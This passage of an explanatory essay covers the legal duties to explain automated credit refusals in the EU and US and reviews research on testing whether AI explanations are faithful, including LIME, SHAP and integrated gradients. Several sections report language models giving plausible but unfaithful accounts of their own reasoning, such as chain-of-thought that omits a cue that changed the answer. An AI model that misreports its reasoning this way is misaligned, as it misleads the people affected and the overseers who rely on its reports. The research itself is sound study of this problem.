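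Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the delay includes most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The question remains open, but the literal reading, that Article 86 is not delayed, seems better. The legislators named the parts they wanted to delay, and a lender does not need a technical standard to answer a request for an explanation.

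The Omnibus did delay a related duty, in Article 26(11), to tell people that a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. Until December 2027, applicants may therefore have a right to ask about a system even though the AI Act does not yet require anyone to tell them about it.

### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must notify applicants they refuse, even if the applicant doesn't ask. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives the deadline as 30 days. According to the rule's text in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender can either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they may request them within 60 days. An informal enquiry can trigger this duty. In an example from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender has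 denied an application if it tells someone enquiring about a mortgage that it would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under the rule, as quoted by a contributor to BankersOnline, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the wording quoted by the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Like the European court's phrase "actually applied", this wording requires the lender to disclose what caused the decision.

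The CFPB issued two circulars on what this means for AI. In Circular 2022-03, it told creditors that they must still give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them that the checklist of reasons on Regulation B's sample forms would often not be enough. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

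The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted. The regulation still requires specific reasons and makes no exception for algorithms. Guidance from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. The withdrawal's main practical effect is probably that the CFPB is less likely to pursue a lender that ticks the closest reason on a sample form.

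### Letters to the refused applicant

Suppose the fictional lender's software refused the applicant with no human involved. If the applicant asked for an explanation under the GDPR, this letter should be enough:

> Our system automatically refused your loan application. It used three facts about you: your income is high, your debt is high, and you live in a postcode where many borrowers have defaulted. You scored 30, and we approve applicants who score 50 or more. Your income raised your score. Your debt and your postcode each lowered it, and having both lowered it further. You would have got the loan without the high debt, or with the same debt in a postcode with fewer defaults.

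The lender could leave out the formula, the points for each feature, the network's weights and the loan records used to train it. It would have to include the postcode, because the applicant must be able to tell which of their data the system used. The applicant is also entitled to the score, since the court treats a profile that a company creates about someone as that person's data.

If Article 86 also applies, the lender should add something about the system's role:

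> An AI system calculated your score. We refuse every application that scores below 50, and no employee reviewed yours, so the system strongly influenced the decision.

The letter could still omit the code and any detailed account of how the network works. If a loan officer had made the decision, the letter would also have to describe the officer's part in it.

The American letter could be much shorter:

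> We have refused your loan application. The principal reasons are the amount of your existing debt and the default rate in the area where you live.

The lender would add its name and address, its federal regulator's name and address, and a statement that the law bans credit discrimination. Under Regulation B, it could omit the score, the applicant's income, the extra penalty for having both debt and the postcode, and what would have changed the result. The first letter could also omit the reasons if it told the applicant how to request them.

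The lender's original letter, "refused for high debt", would fail under the GDPR because it omits the postcode. Under Regulation B, the lender could try to defend the letter by pointing out that debt alone deducts 15 points and the postcode alone only 10. That defence is weak because the same applicant would have got the loan in another postcode, which makes the postcode a principal reason too.

None of these letters has to mention that the lender's own policy forbids using postcodes. The longer letters tell the applicant what caused the refusal, but the applicant would still have to find out about the policy to show that the refusal was unjustified.

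### The case against a right to explanation

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of AI cannot do what reason-giving does in law. They identify four functions of giving reasons: it improves the decision, helps people challenge it, respects the people involved as autonomous agents, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. The first function does not apply when a network makes the decision.

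On the second, they argue that current methods mostly produce clues that experts can investigate but laypeople can seldom use. The lender also has a reason to be vague, because the applicant wants to use the explanation to overturn the result. On the third, they question whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy at all.

Finally, they think explanations are too effective at conferring authority. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. Language models can also write convincing defences of wrong answers.

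The strongest reply is that, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the information is mainly meant to let the person express a view and contest the decision. Contesting it requires an applicant who can use the explanation and someone at the lender who has to answer, but it does not require the network to respond to reasons. An applicant who learns that their postcode counted can object that the lender has the wrong address, or that it should not use addresses at all.

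The lender's staff choose the model and its inputs. If they have to tell every refused applicant about the postcode, they have some reason to ask whether it belongs in the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might influence designers and users in this way, but expect the effect to be small. The duty to explain may also affect which model a lender buys. Under European law, a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from explaining its decisions, so a lender that cannot accurately explain its network's decisions may have to switch to a formula its staff can understand.

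This reply works only if the explanation accurately describes what the model computed. The law gives applicants few ways to check this, so they have little protection against a fluent but false explanation. The European court did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, which would have let CK check the agency's account herself. When an organisation claims secrecy, an authority or a court does the checking. An American applicant receives two short phrases and nothing to compare them with. The Austrian manual cites several studies in which many organisations ignored requests for information or gave legally inadequate answers.

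## Faithfulness and the tests for it

Researchers can test an explanation in ways an applicant cannot, by changing the model's inputs, weights or internal states and seeing how this affects the output or the explanation. These tests check different things, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

### Faithful about what?

An explanation contains one or more claims about how the model produced an output. It is faithful about each claim to the extent that the claim is true of the model's computation.

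The explanation "Your debt and your postcode lowered your score" is faithful about which inputs mattered but doesn't describe how the network combined them. "The system takes off a fixed number of points for debt and a fixed number for the postcode" names the same inputs but misdescribes the processing, because the network takes off an extra 15 points when an applicant has both.

Claims about internal steps are more demanding still. The tidy network described earlier has a unit that outputs 1 when debt and postcode are both 1. A second network could instead have a unit that outputs 1 for people with neither:

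$$g = \max(0,\; 1 - D - P)$$

$$\text{score} = 65 + 20I - 30D - 25P - 15g$$

This network gives the same score as the first for all eight possible applications, so nobody could tell the two apart by submitting applications. But the explanation "The network applies a special penalty for combining debt with a high-default postcode" describes only the first network's steps.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use rest on three assumptions: that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, and that each part of the input contributes independently. The two networks violate the first assumption, and the extra penalty violates the third. A test can still be useful when its assumption fails, but its result needs more careful interpretation.

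Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against asking people whether an explanation seems faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model. An explanation can also help people with a task without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

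### Deleting or keeping the named features

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, deleting them should change the output, and keeping only them should not. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language-processing models, turned this into two measures. Let $m(x)$ be the model's confidence in its original answer to the input $x$, and let $r$ be the part of the input that the explanation names:

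$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the input with the named part deleted. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the named words were deleted. For sufficiency, a *low* score is better, since it means the model stayed nearly as confident with only those words. Both scores need a baseline. Deleting random words from film reviews lowered one model's confidence by 0.058 on average, so an explanation of that model needs a comprehensiveness above 0.058 to show that the words it names matter more than random ones.

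The fictional lender's network gives a score instead of a confidence, but we can use the number of points below the threshold of 50 as a proxy for confidence in a refusal. The refused applicant is 20 points below. Deleting the debt raises the score to 60, 10 points above the threshold, so the comprehensiveness of "debt" is 20 − (−10) = 30.

| Features named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency if deleted income becomes "low" | Sufficiency if deleted income becomes "high" |
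|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Debt and postcode | 40 | −20 | 0 |

The fuller explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. The sufficiency result depends heavily on what the tester substitutes for the deleted income, because the network cannot represent "income unknown". If the tester enters 0, the network processes the application as one with low income and high debt, scores it 35 and refuses it, so "debt" looks almost sufficient. If the tester enters a high income instead, the same debt gives a score of 55, which is an approval. The choice of substitute can therefore decide whether the misleading letter passes.

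Deletion can also miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same decision without it. A low-income applicant with high debt in a high-default postcode scores 40 with the debt deleted and 35 with the postcode deleted, and both scores are refusals. A tester who deleted one feature at a time and looked only at the decision would conclude that neither mattered.

### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

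A real person could submit any of the altered loan applications above. But deleting part of a photograph or a sentence usually produces an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail on it for that reason, whether or not the deleted part was important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They used a network that correctly classified 76.7% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network's accuracy fell largely because it had not been trained on images like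 them.

Their remedy is remove-and-retrain. The tester deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from both the training and the test images, then trains a new network and measures how far its accuracy falls. A larger fall counts as evidence of a better ranking. But the new network is not the one whose decisions the method explained, and the score covers a whole dataset, so the procedure cannot check the explanation of one decision.

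The remove-and-retrain test can also give better scores to maps that are no more faithful to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the maps that explanation methods produced before using them to delete pixels. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is apparently because blurred maps delete solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than deleting scattered pixels. They also give a two-pixel counterexample in which the correct label always equals the first pixel. A map that correctly shows a model's reliance on the second pixel scores worse than one that always marks the first and contains no information about the model. The test therefore partly measures what is informative in the data rather than what the model used.

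In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that the usual objection is incomplete. For a given trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the drop in confidence. Training on inputs with replaced features would produce a different model.

Another reason they think deletion is still misleading is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but a deletion test can reflect accidents such as the random starting weights. For example, a model may have learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester may delete a word by replacing it with a special blank symbol. Every test then compares the model's answer for the word with its answer for the blank. The blank never appeared in training, so the answer for it depends largely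 on those accidents.

Hase and colleagues propose showing the model altered inputs during training, by adding a copy of each example with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It is practical for a lender that is still building its model, but a regulator who receives a finished network cannot use it. Another option is to restrict the test to realistic inputs, but this can take a lot of computation. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that even for a decision tree, finding a set of features that guarantees the output is easy without this restriction but can become NP-hard with it, so no known method solves every case quickly.

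*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) lists further complications with language models. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also still classify a review as positive after a tester has deleted every word that expressed an opinion. That could mean an explanation citing those words was unfaithful, or that the model filled the gap using what it had learned in training. Repeating each run and making irrelevant edits for comparison would at least separate the effect of a deletion from ordinary variation.

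### Randomising the weights

In 2018 many researchers still judged *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels a method scores as important, partly by how sensible they looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and produced the map again after each stage. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced.

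Some maps did change, including those from plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and from a method called GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions without using a trained model. A convincing outline of a bird is therefore not good evidence that the network recognised the bird, since an edge detector can produce one from the photograph alone.

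Tests of a third method, integrated gradients, showed how unreliable visual inspection is. The bird remained visible in the method's maps after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the signs of the maps' values, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map for a medical scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

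*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, describes passing the weight check as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A program that printed "your existing debt is too high" for every refused applicant would fail, since it would print the same for a randomised network. But a program that chose its reasons at random would pass, because its output would change even though it had nothing to do with the network.

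Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps made of random noise get close to the best possible score, because the check rewards maps that differ before and after the model's weights are randomized. They also showed that a faithful map may stay much the same when only the later layers are randomized. If the earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map will mark the lake's surface as irrelevant both before and after the change. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the weight check but clearly beat several gradient methods on a deletion test that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy.

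That argument does not justify trusting a map that stays the same when no trained layer is left. The check therefore gives good reason to distrust such a map, but it is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change.

### Planting a cue

When a language model explains itself in prose, a tester cannot easily delete the part of the input that the explanation names. A common alternative is to add something to the input and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the tester inserts one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. The word must have caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

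Now suppose the fictional lender uses a language model that writes the reasons for its own decisions. A tester takes 100 applications and adds a line to each saying that the branch manager has doubts about the applicant. The line changes 40 of the decisions.

| | Explanation mentions the line | Explanation omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line changed the decision | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Line did not change the decision | 5 | 55 | 60 |
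| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The simplest measure is that the model admitted the line's influence in half of the 40 cases. But a model that repeated every line of every application would score 100% on that measure. Cheah and colleagues therefore use the correlation between influence and mention, which counts all four cells:

$$\phi = \frac{20 \times 55 - 20 \times 5}{\sqrt{40 \times 60 \times 25 \times 75}} = \frac{1000}{2121} \approx 0.47$$

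A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned the line exactly when it changed the decision. The researchers assign a score of 0 to a model that always or never mentions the line, since the formula then divides zero by zero. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which introduced this form of the test, proves that a model can expect a score above zero only if its explanations contain some information about which insertions mattered.

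An earlier version, in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), measured influence by how far the insertion shifted the model's probabilities. This detects the influence of a line that raises the probability of refusal from 55% to 95% without changing the decision. The later paper found that the simpler yes/no version predicted most of the variation in the earlier scores, so it proposed using the simpler version.

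A high correlation shows that the explanations track the kind of influence the tester planted, but it is no evidence that they would mention another kind, such as a postcode. A mention can also be superficial, since a model may quote the manager's line while giving something else as the reason.

A low correlation is ambiguous too. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this kind of test fails to distinguish omissions from errors. Any short text about a network's computation must omit a great deal. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the cue test were judged faithful by other tests. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for producing answers, the share that mentioned the cue rose, to as much as 90% in some settings, which suggests that some of the omissions were due to limited space. For the applicant,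 though, an omission can matter as much as a falsehood, because a letter that leaves out the manager's opinion conceals what they would most want to challenge, even though every statement in it is true.

The test also becomes less informative as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models are less easily swayed by planted cues. If the manager's line had changed only two decisions in 100, the tester would have learned almost nothing about how the model explains the other 98.

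### Predicting the model on new inputs

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. Their observer is a second language model, which is given a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. Simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy between these two conditions.

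The same gain means more when few errors are left to remove, so they divide it by the largest gain possible. If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, then

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{0.78 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = \frac{0.08}{0.30} \approx 0.27$$

The predictor made 30 errors per 100 questions without the explanations and 22 with them, so the explanations removed 27% of its errors. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations made the predictor worse.

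The result depends on which new questions the tester chooses. Suppose the fictional refusal has two explanations, "high debt" and "high debt together with a high-default postcode", and a predictor applies each one literally, expecting everyone else to get the loan. The tester first tries the three applicants who differ from the refused one in a single feature. "High debt" predicts two of the three outcomes correctly, and the fuller explanation predicts all three. The tester then adds the three applicants who differ in two features. The misleading "high debt" letter now scores the same as the fuller explanation, four out of six, because the fuller one omits that a low income changes the effect of debt or postcode alone.

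Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed in at most two features. They criticised earlier tests that inserted random words, which are often irrelevant, and tests whose new questions differed too much from the original. In one example of the second problem, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and concludes that the hummingbird is heavier. A new question about a pea and a dollar bill mostly tests whether the predictor knows the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

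An explanation might also help because it contains sensible remarks about the subject. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer, and compared the gains. Inconsistent answers also limit the score. Even a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer could have reached a normalised gain of only 78%. Finally, because the measure is an average, a gain of 27% across thousands of questions is compatible with some explanations being badly misleading, possibly including the only one an applicant receives.

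### Changing internal states

The two loan networks described above give the same score for every input, but intervening on their internal states can tell them apart. If a network applies a special penalty for combining debt with the postcode, then forcing the relevant unit to 0 without changing the application should raise the score by 15 points, from 30 to 45. This happens in the first network, but in the second the unit is already at 0 for this applicant, so the score stays at 30.

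A score of 45 still leads to a refusal, so the intervention supports the claim that the unit lowered the score by 15 points, but not the claim that the unit alone caused the refusal.

In a realistic network, nobody knows in advance which units to change. One approach is to run the network on the refused applicant and on a person who differs only in postcode, then copy the second person's activation at one layer into the first run. If this raises the score from 30 to 55, that layer carries the postcode's whole effect. This is an example of *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through an intermediate stage.

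The stage can also be text, such as a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut this reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after the cut, it did not depend on the missing text, although that text may still have described the model's reasons accurately. Zaman and Srivastava applied mediation analysis to planted cues and found that a cue could change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the cue.

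Interventions have a version of the unfamiliar-input problem. Forcing the first network's unit to 3 would lower the applicant's score to 0, but that unit only ever outputs 0 or 1, so the result is irrelevant to any real decision. An intervention that has no effect can also mislead, because other units may carry the same information. A successful intervention shows only that a state matters. We would need to see how the state responds to many other applications to know whether "debt combined with postcode" is the right name for it.

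### When the tests disagree

Tests of faithfulness often disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures of faithfulness to explanations from four language models. On one question-answering dataset, the measures gave opposite results about 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* attributes such conflicts to the different assumptions behind the tests, which may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

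Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the tests check different claims and both results can be correct. The letter that names only debt scores well on a deletion test because debt mattered, but it fails to predict what happens to the same person in another postcode. But if two tests are meant to check the same claim and still disagree this often, at least one is a poor test. A lender that reports "our explanations passed a faithfulness test" tells readers little unless it also states which claim it tested.

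### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining opaque models because "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched a model completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use the explanation and discard the original. An explanation worth having alongside the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. The person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case, so they have no good grounds to trust the explanation or the model.

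An explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still give a false account of how the model works. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that Black people will be arrested. That rule would be a false account of the first model, which does not use race.

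Rudin also argues that opaque models are often unnecessary. When data consist of meaningful fields, such as age or number of convictions, Rudin reports that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts that requires more than 130 inputs. On data from a Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the organisation must prove that no readable model is similarly accurate, and predicts that this would rule out nearly all opaque models in such decisions.

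One reply is that an incomplete account can be true. The lender's statement "you would have got the loan in another postcode" covers only one applicant and one change, but it is completely true, and the lender can confirm it by running the network once. It differs from an explanation as Rudin defines it, which is a second model meant to replicate most of what the first one does. A replica that is simpler than the original will usually be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations lose information, and conclude that researchers should measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input, instead of rejecting every method that has a counterexample.

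This reply refutes "must be wrong" as a general claim, but it doesn't resolve the worry about trust, because someone still has to check the particular statement and the applicant cannot. The lender or a regulator can fairly easily check statements about what the model would do on another input, but statements about its internal steps are much harder to check.

The other reply is that readable models are not available for every task. Rudin concedes that they can take considerable expertise and computing power to build, and that readability is harder to even define for images. No existing readable model can do the same range of work as a large language model. The proposed ban would not apply in such cases, because it applies only where an equally good readable model exists. Apparent readability also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers once treated attention weights, the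 numbers that set how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

Rudin's argument is convincing for the fictional lender. The lender has three meaningful inputs and a short formula that gives exactly the same scores as its network, so it has no good reason to keep the network and test explanations of it. A company whose system reads medical scans or free text may have no such formula. It would then have to choose between using tested explanations and not using the system for that decision.

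## How much each input counted: feature attribution

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For the refused loan, one possible set of numbers is +20 for income, −22.5 for debt and −17.5 for postcode. A lender can use the inputs with the largest negative numbers as the reasons in a refusal letter. Three of the best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. All three compare the application with others, most of them invented, and differ mainly in which ones they use.

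### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The program makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs, and copies close to the original count for more in the fit than distant ones. The weights in the fitted sum are the attributions. In symbols, LIME finds the sum $g$ that minimises

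$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-d(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for the copy $z$, $d(z)$ is the copy's distance from the original, and $\sigma$ is a width the user chooses. Limiting the number of features in $g$ keeps the explanation short.

The fictional lender's model accepts only eight different applications, so the program can try them all. Suppose each changed feature halves a copy's weight. The best fit is then

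$$g = 56.7 + 20I - 25D - 20P$$

This gives the applicant 31.7 points, but their real score is 30. A weighted sum has no term for the combination of debt and postcode, so the fit can only approximate the extra 15-point penalty by spreading it over the two. A width at which each change cuts the weight to a quarter is no more or less correct, but it gives debt −27 and postcode −22.

LIME can still be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the program had learned a quirk of the data that would not help it elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close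 to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of copies also adds some uncertainty.

### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a *baseline*, a reference input. The program starts from the baseline and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. It does this for every possible order, and a feature's average change is its Shapley value:

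$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Take as the baseline someone with a low income, no high debt and an address in another postcode, who scores 50. Three features can be switched in six orders. Income adds 20 points in all of them. Debt takes off 15 points in the three orders where it comes before the postcode and 30 in the three where it comes after, which averages −22.5. The postcode takes off 10 or 25, which averages −17.5. The total is

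$$20 - 22.5 - 17.5 = -20$$

which is exactly the drop from 50 to 30.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The attributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its usual weights can break these conditions, as the 31.7 above illustrates. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, which gives a practical way to estimate them.

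This uniqueness result determines how to divide the gap between the applicant and a baseline, but somebody has to choose the baseline first.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in one input, so it can miss an input that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

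Their solution was to add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough. The attributions again add up to the gap between the two outputs.

For the loan, the line runs through applications in which income, debt and postcode are all 0.1, then all 0.2, and so on up to 1. In the tidy network described earlier, the unit for the combined penalty is $\max(0, D + P - 1)$, which becomes positive halfway along the line. Debt's gradient is −15 before that point and −30 after it, so debt gets the average, −22.5. The same calculation gives the postcode −17.5. Both results match the Shapley values.

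But a network could instead use the unit $\max(0,\, 2D + P - 2)$. This also outputs 1 when debt and postcode are both 1 and 0 otherwise, so all eight scores stay the same. It switches on two thirds of the way along the line and is twice as sensitive to debt as to the postcode. Integrated gradients now give −25 to debt and −15 to the postcode. The difference comes entirely from how the two networks score impossible applicants, such as someone with 0.8 of a high debt. Shapley values are the same for both networks because they use only inputs in which each feature is either fully present or absent.

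Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which integrated gradients and Shapley values differ for the same function. The output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credit the first input with the whole increase, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to their original claims that integrated gradients are the only method with certain properties, and proves uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

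One of the original conditions set by Sundararajan and colleagues is that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. This is reasonable for a question about inputs, but it means that attributions from any method that meets it contain no information about a network's internal steps. The two loan networks in the discussion of faithfulness give the same output even for fractional inputs, so their attributions are identical even though their units differ.

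### Whoever chooses the baseline chooses the reason

The same refusal has very different Shapley values against different baselines.

| Baseline | Its score | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, no high debt, another postcode | 50 | +20 | −22.5 | −17.5 |
| The same applicant without the debt | 60 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| The same applicant in another postcode | 55 | 0 | 0 | −25 |
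| Average applicant in the same postcode | 35 | +10 | −15 | 0 |

Each row correctly answers a different question. The debt alone explains why this person scored 30 when someone without it would have scored 60, and the postcode explains why they scored 30 when the same person in another postcode would have scored 55. A lender that wanted to write "refused for high debt" could pick the second row and report an accurate calculation.

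The last row is more realistic, because SHAP usually averages over a set of reference cases instead of using one. The reference set here is the applicants in the postcode, assuming that half have high incomes and half have high debt. Because they all live in the same postcode, the postcode gets zero even though it helped to cause the decision. A lender could still defend this reference set on the grounds that it compares the applicant with similar people.

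Credit researchers have to make this choice in practice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. It groups related inputs into factors that an applicant could understand, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile. If the fictional lender used this procedure and its reference were an approved person with a high income, no high debt and another postcode, the notice would list debt first, at −22.5, and the postcode second, at −17.5. If the reference were the approved person who differs only in postcode, the notice would give the postcode as the only reason.

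*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) takes its references from real applicants who passed, and acknowledges that the Shapley rule doesn't determine which of them to use. Grouping inputs also loses detail. If a group of inputs about revolving credit lowered someone's score, the group's number doesn't show whether the cause was a high balance or a low limit.

Some kinds of data have a fairly natural baseline, such as the black image that Sundararajan and colleagues use for object recognition. But according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tables of personal data rarely have a neutral reference point, and using zeros, means or medians can change the attributions fundamentally. The way a lender records its data also matters. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into ranges can make a person's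 age look more or less important.

The best way to choose a baseline is to consider why someone wants the attribution. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the advantaged group as its baseline because a discrimination audit needs to know whether the decision would differ if the system treated the candidate as a member of that group. Similarly, someone checking compliance with the lender's rule against using postcodes should compare the applicant with the same person living elsewhere, which gives −25. Where nothing settles the choice, a lender should at least report the baseline alongside the attribution, as *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on models of physical systems, advises.

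### Impossibility theorems

Even with a fixed baseline, attributions often fail to answer the questions people use them for. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). Their theorems cover methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output at the baseline. It is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model does.

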